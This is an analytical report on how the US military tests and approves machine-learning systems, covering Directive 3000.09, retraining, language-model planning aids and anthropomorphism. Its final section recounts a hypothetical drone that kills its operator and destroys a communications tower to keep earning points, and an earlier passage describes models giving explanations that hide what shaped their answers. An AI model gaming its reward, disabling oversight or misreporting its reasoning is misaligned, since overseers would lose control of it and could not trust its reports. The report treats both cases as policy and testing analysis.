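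Eight weapon programs that the auditors examined showed no sign of having adopted the companies' practices. Nearly half had not asked testers for advice while writing their acquisition strategies. Air Force officials said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. At the Air Force Test Center, programs traditionally did not learn what testers had found until someone signed the final report. That delay is worse for a program that replaces its model every few months, because the report may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

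The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft to the department, Hegseth ordered a more adaptable approach to testing but also less test oversight. Staff cuts at DOT&E had begun in May. GAO did not assess the effects of those changes.

Repeated testing suits learned systems better than a single sequence of tests does, but GAO recommends it mainly as a way to deliver weapons faster. Repeated testing alone does not produce enough evidence about any one version. Suppose a program releases a new detector every month and runs 300 trials on each without a failure. After ten months it has 3,000 failure-free trials, but it has shown only that each version fails less than about once in 100 trials. Adding the trials together would mean assuming, as in ordinary software testing, that all ten versions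 behave alike.

Testers also need access to what they are testing. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many of machine-learning researchers' methods are inadequate for defense programs, because one organization builds the system and another tests it. A company's own engineers can inspect a model's training data and parameters. According to the guidebook, government testers sometimes cannot send inputs to the model on its own and can only watch how the complete system behaves. They can still search for typical failures that way, but if a combat vehicle misses a target, they will have trouble telling whether the camera or the detector was at fault.

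### What language models add

Language models make all of this harder, and the Pentagon's two test documents give little help with them. The manual excludes generative AI, and the Department of Defense left most of the subject to later editions of its guidebook, describing the testing of such models as "still in its infancy". Even so, developers now advertise automated systems that both analyze battlefield data and act on it, as Probasco, Burtell and colleagues observe in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*.

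The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. In a series of Air Force experiments called DASH, AI planning aids proposed courses of action, some of which were not viable. The official who described the results said the errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense (2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. A grader who did not know the weapon would have passed that plan.

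A panel of experts must therefore judge whether plans meet a requirement to be "viable", and experts are scarce and may disagree. The rule about 3,000 clean trials still holds, but someone has to grade each one. At half an hour per plan, grading 3,000 plans would take one planner about nine months full-time.

Testers can avoid some of the grading by checking how the output responds to a change in the input. This method is called metamorphic testing. The guidebook gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not alter a language program's output. A tester could give a planning aid the same target twice, once under clear skies and once under cloud. If it recommends the infrared weapon both times, something is probably wrong, and the tester can see this without deciding what the best plan would be. The method finds only the kinds of error a tester thinks to look for, but testers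 can run it thousands of times overnight.

Pfaff would test the whole staff that uses the model instead of the model itself. Evaluators would ask whether people and software together notice the relevant conditions, explain them plausibly, and revise those explanations as events unfold. Commanders already judge combat units in roughly this way. The proposal is a sensible way to evaluate plans that have no correct answer, but it sets no thresholds, so two evaluators could watch the same exercise and reach opposite verdicts. Evaluators should also keep the narrower tests, because some questions, such as whether an infrared sensor can see through cloud, do have a correct answer.

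Frequent updates leave little time for such testing. To finish 3,000 trials within the 30 days that Hegseth's strategy allows for deploying a new model, testers would have to run and grade 100 every day. A quicker check is to give the old and new versions the same tasks and have experts read only the answers that differ in substance. The Department of Defense's manual includes a version of this, called differential testing. This check requires that the old version still be available, and it misses any error that both versions make. Such errors may be common, since Guo and colleagues found that different models often fail on the same question for the same reason.

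The benchmark scores that vendors publish are useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but a unit under that kind of pressure may also rely on them as evidence that a model suits its mission. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its mix of tasks differs from the unit's, which is the same weakness the farmland and desert test had. Many benchmarks are also public, so a model may have been trained on their questions. Benchmarks favor tasks with answers that are easy to score, which leaves out much of what a planning staff does. A unit would learn more from a few hundred tasks drawn from its own past exercises, run on its own hardware and graded by planners who know which weapons work under cloud.

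## Can a one-time approval cover a system that changes?

A vendor may deliver a new version of a model every month, but the Pentagon's highest-level approval of an autonomous weapon comes only twice, before formal development and before fielding. Directive 3000.09 has required this senior review since 2012. The department revised the directive in January 2023, partly because AI had advanced so much. The directive sets no expiry date for either approval, so whether an updated weapon needs another one depends on how much it can change before it counts as a new weapon.

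### Which weapons need senior review

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, whether or not it learns. The Harpy therefore counts as autonomous, but a missile that uses a learned model only to steer does not.

The Department of Defense does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts some autonomous weapons, including those that an operator supervises to defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against sudden or massed attacks, provided the targets are objects and not people. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some kinds of jamming, are also exempt. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980, as an example of an operator-supervised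 defensive weapon. Its operator can switch on an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track.

Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on tactics alone. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures meant to ensure that the seeker detects only targets an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected target, but a model of tank does not. The same missile, with the same software, is therefore semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a formation that scouts have just located, and autonomous when the crew sends it into a valley to look for tanks of that type. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in the second way.

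Gubrud (2015) objected that the semi-autonomous category permitted weapons intended to kill people. The objection has some force for a seeker that uses machine learning, because the model has the same weaknesses whether the weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous. But good tactics reduce the chance that a school bus is in view when the seeker switches on.

### What the reviewers check

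Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. Engineers can build and test prototypes without either approval. But fielding includes any operational use, so a prototype used in war needs the second approval.

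The officials verify seven things each time. Before development, they look mainly at the design and plans. The weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keep its attacks within a set time and area, and take account of risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they look for results, including realistic tests, trained operators and a completed legal review. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's environment, its data and how units use it.

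None of these items includes an error rate or a number of trials. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence", and the reviewers decide what is sufficient. That is reasonable in a policy that covers everything from missiles to ground robots, since an error rate that is tolerable for one may make no sense for another. But it limits the quality of the review to how well the officials can interpret a test summary, with support from a working group that includes staff from DOT&E and the CDAO.

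One of the checks requires tests to show that the system can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behavior. For a learned system, that usually means retraining, and a quickly retrained version may still have the fault or have a new one. The check could therefore mislead a reviewer who holds the software assumption.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver can cover both approvals and both checklists, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate section that contains the directive's testing rules. As written, the directive therefore still requires realistic testing for a weapon that enters service under a waiver, but the three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the testing was good enough. The waiver clause sets no time limit.

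### What the 2023 revision added

The revised directive kept the two approvals and the rule on human judgment much the same, but a comparison with the Department of Defense's 2012 text shows larger changes for learned systems. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told reporters at the time that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
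|---|---|---|
| AI | No mention | Must follow the department's ethical principles and pass tests of robustness |
| Items that reviewers verify | 11 | 14 |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on when to repeat the review | New review if the weapon differs substantially from what officials approved |
| Software tests after a change | A regression test | "Best-available" methods |
| Monitoring after fielding | No explicit requirement | Required, for changes in design or environment |
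| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |
| Drones that lose contact with their operator | To be exempt, must not select new targets on their own | No separate rule, but any intended autonomous mode ends the exemption |

Dropping the regression test, a rerun of old tests, made sense for retrained models, but the replacement is vaguer. The revised text also leaves DOT&E to direct more of the testing after a system changes, and that office has since lost staff.

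The change to the waiver is smaller than it looks. A waiver removes the senior officials' check that a legal review took place, but another section still requires the services to carry out the review.

The last row matters when jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot. Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that some Ukrainian drones can now finish an attack on their own if this happens in the last kilometer. An American drone that finished an attack on a target its pilot had already picked could still count as semi-autonomous. One designed to look for a new target after losing contact would need senior review.

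Some of the directive's testing language is still based on ordinary software. Testers must examine each new "operating state" of a weapon, and may have to retest the whole system if the pattern of transitions between states changes. This suits a program with a few modes, such as searching, tracking and attacking. But a retrained seeker can have the same modes, and switch between them in the same way, yet attack different trucks. A tester who looked only for new modes would conclude that almost nothing had changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reads the term broadly and gives machine learning as an example of something that changes the operating state. The directive's own definition, a variable or vector "reflecting the status of the system", does not settle whether retraining does so. Another clause calls for appropriate testing after "any further changes",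 so a retrained seeker should still get some testing.

### Does a retrained model need a new review?

Before the revision, Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised this question in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). He warned that repeating the whole approval process after each retraining could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. If engineers retrained one weapon every month, and each version needed both approvals from three officials, the department would need 72 senior signatures a year for that weapon.

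Allen proposed that reviewers approve the updating process instead. They would examine how developers gather new training data and test each version, and would list in advance which new features would require another review of the weapon. Allen compares this to how regulators handle software updates in cars.

Under the 2023 directive, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough to fall outside the scope of the original approval. Routine retraining therefore does not automatically trigger a new review. But the directive gives no measure of "substantially", and even "algorithm" is ambiguous. An engineer might use the word for the design of the network and the program that trains it, which can both stay the same however many times a team retrains a seeker. Or the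 engineer might mean the trained model, in which retraining may change every parameter.

It is also unclear who decides whether an old approval still covers a modified weapon. The service that owns the weapon submits it for review, and the working group gives advice when a service asks. The directive calls for programs to document any claim that a weapon falls into an exempt category, but not a claim that a modified weapon is still within an old approval. For a learned system, the second claim may be more doubtful.

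Allen also asked whether being "AI-enabled" should matter at all. If the F-35 program used machine learning to improve one of the aircraft's many sensors, would the whole fighter become an AI-enabled weapon? The revised directive doesn't define the term. Under its structure, using AI doesn't affect whether a weapon needs senior review, but it does add some requirements for weapons that need one. That is a sensible way to decide which weapons to review, because a weapon that picks its own targets deserves scrutiny even if people wrote all its rules.

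The directive is less satisfactory for updates. Retraining can change a system's response to any image, so reviewers have good reason to ask for more evidence after retraining than after an ordinary software update, but the directive gives them no rule for doing so.

### A seeker moves from farmland to desert

Horowitz imagines a missile that turns on a camera seeker after launch, in an area without communications, and destroys the target it identifies. No one can call it back. Suppose a ground-attack version looks for enemy missile launchers, and senior officials have approved it for a theater of green farmland. In tests there, the seeker attacked a civilian truck in 2 of 2,000 scenes (0.1%) that contained trucks but no launcher. The unit that uses the missile now has to fight in a desert.

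The commander could ship the missiles unmodified. The rule on new reviews may not apply then, because it refers to variants and modified versions. Yet distribution shift is most dangerous in this case, because nobody has adapted the model to the sand. Two other clauses help. One requires commanders to use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing and approval, and the other requires the service that owns it to watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests. Both depend on somebody recognizing that the desert is a relevant change. A commander who holds the software assumption may see nothing to report, because the missile passed its tests and has not changed since.

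Alternatively, engineers could retrain the seeker on desert images. The intended environment has then clearly changed, so the new version needs both approvals again unless the original ones already covered deserts. Suppose the new version attacks trucks in 2 of 2,000 desert scenes, the same rate as before. On the old farmland scenes, however, it attacks trucks in 30 of 2,000, which is 15 times the original rate. Reviewers who assumed that retraining had only added a theater would approve the new version for both places, making the missile much more dangerous to farmers. They would do better to approve a particular version for a particular theater, and units would then have to know which version each missile carries.

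A month later, the engineers add more images from the same desert because the seeker has been missing launchers under nets. The mission, environment and targets have not changed, so few people would think to ask for another senior review. On 2,000 fresh desert scenes, the updated seeker attacks trucks in 8, compared with 2 before. The error rate may have quadrupled, but the difference could also be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. Testers would need several thousand more scenes to be reasonably sure, and meanwhile someone has to decide which version to load.

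Allen's proposal would be useful here if the reviewers added a numerical limit. The original approval could require that any version return to them if it attacks trucks in more than 4 of 2,000 test scenes from either theater. That limit would have caught both the farmland problem and the doubtful monthly update, without sending every new version to three senior officials. It would miss errors that the test scenes didn't cover, and a version could still pass by luck if developers tried enough of them.

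### Why most decision-support systems fall outside

The directive explicitly excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program on a server that ranks targets for a staff will usually be outside it. If a weapon itself finds or ranks possible targets but leaves the choice to an operator, it counts as semi-autonomous, so it is subject to the testing rules but not to senior review.

A vehicle detector therefore needs approval from three of the most senior officials in the department if it is built into a munition that dives on whatever the detector marks. The same detector does not need their approval if it sends its marks to an officer who has ten seconds to approve each strike. This difference is justified only if the officer can catch the detector's mistakes in that time.

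In the interview with Schneider, Horowitz worried less about unreliable weapons than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its recommendations too much, because the training and procedures that apply to troops may not apply to those leaders. Horowitz also pointed out that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons. Other policies and the law of war govern the decision to use force.

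In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that directs other weapons. They argue that a program that assigns drones to targets can select and engage in exactly the directive's sense, even though the drones do the flying. This is a good argument for covering software that will one day command drones by itself. But the proposed definition still applies only when no human operator intervenes, so it would not cover most of today's decision aids. A tool that recommends targets would be excluded no matter how quickly people approved its recommendations.

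To cover those tools, the department would need a different trigger for review, such as whether a wrong output could lead to a strike. But that trigger would apply to so many systems, including maps and target databases, that three officials could not review them all.

### What an authorization to operate covers

A decision-support system that never needs senior review still needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. An official grants this authorization after assessors have examined the system's security, including who can log in, how the system protects its data and whether engineers have fixed known vulnerabilities. By signing, the official accepts the remaining security risk.

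The security assessment is worth having because an intruder could steal a model or replace it with a sabotaged one. But assessors check whether an outsider can read or tamper with the system. They don't compare the vehicle detector's marks with the vehicles on the ground, so a detector that mistakes rocks in Utah for trucks could still meet every security requirement. If engineers replace the Selwyn model with one retrained for Utah, on the same server with the same passwords, the security assessment may hardly change while the detector's accuracy changes a great deal.

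Directive 3000.09 requires separate tests of whether a weapon can survive cyberattack and whether its AI is robust, though the two subjects overlap in places. An enemy who paints a truck so that the detector fails to recognize it has attacked the model through its camera without breaking into any computer, and a conventional security assessment could easily miss that.

The name probably adds to the confusion, since a commander who hears that a system is "authorized to operate" may reasonably assume someone has checked whether it works. Program staff in a hurry can also see security approval and performance testing as the same kind of delay. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board to clear such obstacles.

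### Britain starts from AI instead of autonomy

The British Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy applies to AI across British defense, not only to weapons. It therefore covers a planning aid that ranks targets, which Directive 3000.09 usually would not.

The British policy also requires assurance to continue throughout a system's life, and it makes named senior officers responsible for how their defense organizations use AI. This suits a machine-learning system better than two approvals at the start, because someone is still responsible when the system is updated.

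The drawback is that each system gets less scrutiny. Three top officials can look closely at a few weapons a year, but not at every chatbot and maintenance tool in a defense ministry. Britain therefore has to rely on many more people at lower levels who can tell a harmless update from a dangerous one. A duty to keep checking also achieves little if the checks are wrong, such as rerunning a farmland test on a seeker now used in the desert.

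### How often has anyone used the review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. In 2022, Allen wrote that no organization in the department had tried to put a weapon through it, and took this as perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the process was.

Other explanations fit just as well. Breaking Defense suggested that no program had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or that some program had received a waiver. Allen's own article for CSIS suggests that officers may not have applied for permission to build some weapons because they thought those weapons were forbidden. In 2021, an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that policy required a human to authorize each engagement. The policy had no such requirement, and it expressly exempted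 some of the defensive uses the colonel's office might have wanted.

Little has been made public since then. In August 2023, an unnamed senior official said that the department had "started that process" under the revised directive but suggested that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A month later, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. The August remark appears to be the latest direct public evidence that anyone has used the review. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming."

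Congress should know more than outsiders do, because the Congressional Research Service lists laws that require notice of any waiver and a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot see how reviewers have treated a learned seeker, or what they count as a substantial difference. They therefore cannot tell whether the working group has been strict enough to make up for much of the directive's vagueness, or has made it worse by being lenient.

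### Is the directive sound?

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the revision's additional design constraints and review requirements, but criticized it for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. How much the waivers matter depends on how often the department grants them, which is not public. The ambiguity is partly deliberate: the US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" human judgment is a flexible term because no single level suits every weapon and situation. That is a fair defense of "appropriate", but leaving "substantially differ" so open is harder to defend, because whether any senior official reviews the version of a model that a unit takes into combat may depend on how that phrase is interpreted.

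Horowitz considers the directive strong. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and every weapon should meet its requirements anyway, so a service only has to show that its weapon works and is lawful to use. Horowitz calls the review "a simple checklist", while Allen, who also supports the policy, calls it "incredibly rigorous". Both can be right if the items on the checklist are familiar but the evidence for them is hard to produce, as is likely for a seeker trained with machine learning.

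If the checklist mostly repeats existing rules, the review mainly adds attention from senior people. Horowitz expects that attention to increase troops' confidence in the weapons. It may, but the confidence could persist after engineers have replaced the model that the reviewers saw. A "tested" label swayed cadets in the West Point experiment, and an "approved" label on the missile could sway troops in the same way.

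The revision was also supposed to make the policy clearer. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department had treated the old directive as a de facto barrier to autonomous systems. The new text includes a flowchart for determining whether a weapon needs review, and the working group answers questions from program staff. Even so, in June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text contains neither that phrase nor a requirement that a human operator be in the loop.

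This is a misunderstanding of policy rather than of machine learning, but the two kinds of misunderstanding can reinforce each other. An official who believes that a person approves every shot has less reason to ask how the seeker behaves when nobody is supervising it.

### The 2026 rewrite

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review to keep it current with AI. The memorandum does not prescribe new definitions, but it reopened the argument about the directive's existing ones. CSIS's Bondar and Mande want the update to extend the definition to targeting software, while Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the definitions should be updated but not overhauled.

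The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a vendor from secretly replacing the seeker's model. It would do little about the more ordinary risk that a vendor openly delivers a retrained model and an official approves it without knowing what to ask.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth on June 12 to ask whether the department had analyzed how a hurried rewrite might endanger American troops. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong reason to want weapons that work, but that helps only with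 failures they find out about. A missile that hits the wrong truck in an area without communications may send back no sign of the error.

The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a separate bill on review and verification, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Incident reports could be especially useful for learned systems if they recorded the model version in use. Investigators could then tell whether a fault was present when officials approved the weapon or came with a later update.

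Hegseth's 90-day deadline was September 3. It is unclear whether the department met it, and no revised text appears to be public as of early December. The law requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the committees may know whether it has been revised.

Meanwhile, the department is preparing to field many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robotic systems is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The memo requires a yearly review of the directive, but the directive's 2023 text doesn't require one for the weapons approved under it. A revised version could add a yearly weapons review, in which officials would examine every model fielded since their last approval and how each performed on the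 original test scenes.

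## What goes wrong when leaders picture a learned system as a person?

Military officials and their suppliers often describe machines in words meant for people. Boeing and the US Air Force named a drone project "Loyal Wingman". In October 2026, an executive at Qualcomm Government Technologies said that intelligent systems now "understand context, make decisions and take action". The statement appeared in a press release about software that helps drones navigate by camera and detect objects, republished by the military equipment website Soldier Systems (2026).

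Such words do harm only if somebody draws a wrong conclusion from them and acts on it. A program manager who thinks of a system as a "teammate" may expect it to be good at tasks similar to the one it has mastered. A tester who believes it "understands" may assume that its explanation describes how it reached its answer. A commander who "trusts" it may feel that it shares some of the responsibility, as a junior officer would. Any of these beliefs could lead to a bad contract, test or approval, but there is little public evidence that they have.

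### Why soldiers might personify machines

*Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) starts its account of anthropomorphism in military AI with a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues. According to the theory, people explain a machine's behavior in human terms because they know much more about other people than about machines. They do this more when they badly need to predict what the machine will do and when they are lonely. A soldier at an isolated outpost who depends on a drone that nobody can fully explain meets all three conditions. Designers deliberately encourage the habit because people accept humanlike machines more readily.

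Johnson expects several kinds of harm. Soldiers may mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence and then pay less attention to tasks they share with it, such as finding targets. They may blame the machine when something goes wrong. They may also come to care more about a machine on their own side than about people on the other side.

The theory fits soldiers better than the officials who buy and approve systems, since those officials are seldom in danger or alone with a drone. Some of the evidence also concerns reliance in general. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024) illustrates complacency with drivers who had anti-lock brakes and drove faster and closer to the car ahead. Those drivers presumably did not think of the brakes as a person. An officer who relies too heavily on a vehicle detector may also just be used to a machine that usually works, in which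 case describing it in less human terms would not help.

Johnson's argument relies mostly on civilian research because unclassified military studies are scarce, and Johnson calls the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to risky behavior and accidents "anecdotal". Johnson therefore recommends training and monitoring, and does not think the evidence justifies banning humanlike design.

### From the game of Go to war

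In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Some Chinese officials saw this as a turning point that showed AI's potential for the strategizing that war requires, and one strategist said Go and warfare "are quite similar". *Is Artificial Intelligence Made in Humanity's Image?* (Carchidi, 2022) takes both reactions from a report by Elsa Kania and treats them as anthropomorphism. A person who masters Go may well have patience and foresight that are useful elsewhere, but AlphaGo had learned a game with fixed rules, in which both players can see the whole board.

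Carchidi may be a little unfair to the officials, who reportedly made a claim about AI's potential, not about what AlphaGo could do. The claim has held up fairly well as a forecast for the field, since the US Air Force has now tried out AI planning aids. Carchidi doesn't report that anyone bought a war-planning system because its developer had built a good Go player, which would have been a mistake.

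The same mistake is easier to make with less famous systems. Suppose a vendor shows that its vehicle detector can count cars in a parking lot, and the program manager wants it to tell fuel trucks from missile launchers. A human analyst who could do the first task could probably learn the second in an afternoon. If the manager expects the same of the detector, they might leave the second task out of the acceptance test, and the unit would discover in the field that the detector can't tell the two vehicles apart.

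No failed military purchase has been publicly traced to this inference. The closest case is the Air Force's experimental missile detector, which did well from an oblique angle but badly from overhead. A person who knew what the missile looked like would probably have recognized it from overhead too. But nothing in the public account suggests that officials had expected the detector to do so, and a test exposed the weakness.

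Carchidi's remedy is to teach officers some cognitive science. For example, people in the field speak of "target recognition", but human recognition combines vision with memory and reasoning in a way that an image model may not. Such lessons are useful, but they can become outdated as quickly as any other list of what AI cannot do. Carchidi's article repeats Gary Marcus's view that "deep learning is hitting a wall", which progress since 2022 has shown to be wrong.

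### An explanation that may not explain

If a staff officer asks a language model why it recommended striking a particular bridge, the model will generate reasons one token at a time, just as it generated the recommendation. Those reasons may not match the calculation that produced the recommendation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. In one test, they gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to pick A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. Those models are now old, and newer ones often write out long reasoning before they answer. Evaluators learn a good deal about a model from reading this reasoning, but it is still not a transcript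 of the model's calculations.

People also give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking, but a commander who works with a staff officer for months learns how far to believe that officer's explanations. That experience may not help the commander judge a model's explanations.

The most likely harm is to testing. Suppose experts grade 200 plans from a planning aid, of which 40 have a serious flaw. When the experts read only the plans, they catch 30 of the 40. When they also read the model's explanations, which are well written whether or not the plan is sound, they catch only 20. The measured rate of flawed plans falls from 15% to 10%, although the plans are the same. An official who reads the second test report will think the aid is better than it is.

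The metamorphic testing described earlier can also check a model's explanations. If the explanation for recommending an infrared weapon is that the sky was clear, but the model recommends the same weapon under cloud, clear sky was probably not the reason, or at least not a decisive one.

There appears to be no public case of an official approving a military system because its explanations were persuasive. Such a case would be hard to identify because approval documents are unlikely to record what convinced the official.

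### Delegating to something that cannot be held responsible

American commanders can delegate authority to subordinates, but they remain responsible for what those subordinates do. A commander who treats a learned system as a subordinate should therefore feel no less responsible. But a human subordinate can refuse an unlawful order and can be court-martialed for obeying one. A learned system might not refuse and can't be punished, so an official who thinks of it as a human subordinate will count one safeguard too many.

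The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also warned in 2012 that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement" (quoted in Johnson).

The problem can also arise when an official approves a system. Suppose an approval document for the vehicle detector says that "the system decides which objects to report as hostile." The detector reports only objects that reach a minimum score, and a person chose that minimum. A higher minimum means fewer false alarms but more missed hostile objects, so someone had to weigh the danger to bystanders against the danger to troops. If the document attributes that choice to the system, the official may never ask who made it or whether that person had the authority to make it.

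It is unclear whether humanlike machines make people feel less responsible. Johnson's 2023 article reports that people feel less responsible for a task when they work with a humanlike machine. The 2024 article repeats this but adds that humanlike behavior may lead people to hold the designers and operators more responsible. In the closest military case, Israeli officers reportedly treated a machine's target list as if it were a human decision.

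### Human verbs in laws and contracts

Much the same argument applies to legislation. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), the phrase "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a program producing an output and an institution choosing to act on it. People choose the training data, the objective, the threshold and the setting in which the program runs, and should answer for those choices. Brookings also suspects that vendors benefit from the vagueness, because responsibility is harder to assign when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured and sold the system.

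Brookings would reserve "decide" for people and institutions and use verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank" for machines. It would also name the parties involved. For example, an agency would state which contractor runs the face-matching program, who developed it, what data it was trained on and what threshold it uses, rather than writing that "AI verifies identity".

Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "select and engage targets", in which "select" sounds like a considered choice. For a particular missile, a Brookings-style version might be "steers toward any object its model scores above a threshold set by the program office". That wording is clumsy and too narrow for a general definition, but in that missile's documents it would prompt a reviewer to ask what the threshold is and who set it.

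A good requirement needs specific details as well as better verbs. Brookings points out that a requirement to "see an apple" is less useful than one that sets the image conditions, the performance threshold and the tolerance for error. Most of the improvement comes from those details. For example, a requirement that the vehicle detector "detect 90% of vehicles" uses an approved verb but doesn't specify the terrain or the acceptable rate of false alarms.

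A vendor can also use a human name and still make claims that a buyer can check, unlike the claim that a system "understands context". Near Earth Autonomy calls its helicopter autopilot "Captain". In a release that Soldier Systems republished in November 2026, the company reports that the helicopter followed terrain at 300 feet and responded to hold commands sent from more than 45 nautical miles away.

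Brookings gives no example of a court or a buyer deciding differently because of a verb, and it expects more precise language to help only "at the margin". That seems about right, and making the language more precise would take very little effort.

### Do people act on the way they talk?

One experiment tested part of the link between words and beliefs. Researchers put 44 people into pairs, and each pair flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a synthetic pilot, a computer program that acted as the third team member. They recorded how often people talked about the pilot as a person or as an object, then compared this with questionnaire answers on trust and anthropomorphism and with how well the teams did.

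People who talked about the pilot as a person did not trust it more or rate it as more humanlike, although those who talked about it as an object rated it as less trustworthy and less humanlike. Neither way of talking was related to team performance. Over time, the two people in each team became more alike in how much they personified the pilot and how much they trusted it. The researchers concluded that people personify machines to make communication easier. Someone can talk about a machine as a person without having false beliefs about it, just as a sailor can call a ship "she".

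This finding counts against the idea that human words lead directly to misplaced trust. But with only 22 teams, a correlation with team performance would have had to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants also chose their own words, whereas a program manager usually reads words that a vendor chose.

Giving the machine itself human features seems to have a clearer effect. In a driving-simulator experiment that Waytz, Heafner and Epley published in 2014, 100 people used either an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the humanlike car more than the plain self-driving car, and blamed it less when another driver caused a simulated crash. Both self-driving cars drove equally well, so the extra trust was not based on performance.

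In 2016, de Visser and colleagues published three experiments that more closely resemble the problem of distribution shift. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Their trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, especially when they were more uncertain. An operator whose vehicle detector reports detections in a friendly voice might therefore take longer to notice that it has become less accurate over the desert.

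None of these experiments involved officials who buy or approve systems. Researchers could give two groups of acquisition officers summaries of the same test, one saying that a detector "recognizes" vehicles and "understands" terrain and the other giving only scores and test conditions, and ask each officer where the detector should be allowed to operate. If the two groups gave similar answers, reformers could focus on what the summaries leave out instead of which verbs they use.

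### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying enemy air-defense missiles, but a human operator had to approve each attack. When the operator refused, the drone lost the chance to score, so it killed the operator. After engineers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

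The society published a summary of the talk, and news organizations around the world reported the story as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

The drone story describes a badly designed scoring rule, though many people heard it as a story about mutiny. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, earns 10 points for each one it destroys, and the operator refuses permission for three. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, and one that kills the operator first earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would cut the second total to 50, making obedience the better option. But a drone that destroys the communications tower instead would still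 earn 100, because the penalty doesn't cover the tower.

The engineers could also award 10 points each time the drone holds its fire after a refusal. Obedience would then earn 100 points as well, so the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator. But it could start proposing farmhouses as targets, because holding fire after a refusal would earn as much as a strike. Scoring rules are hard to get right, and a reviewer would learn more by asking to see the rule than by asking whether the drone is loyal.

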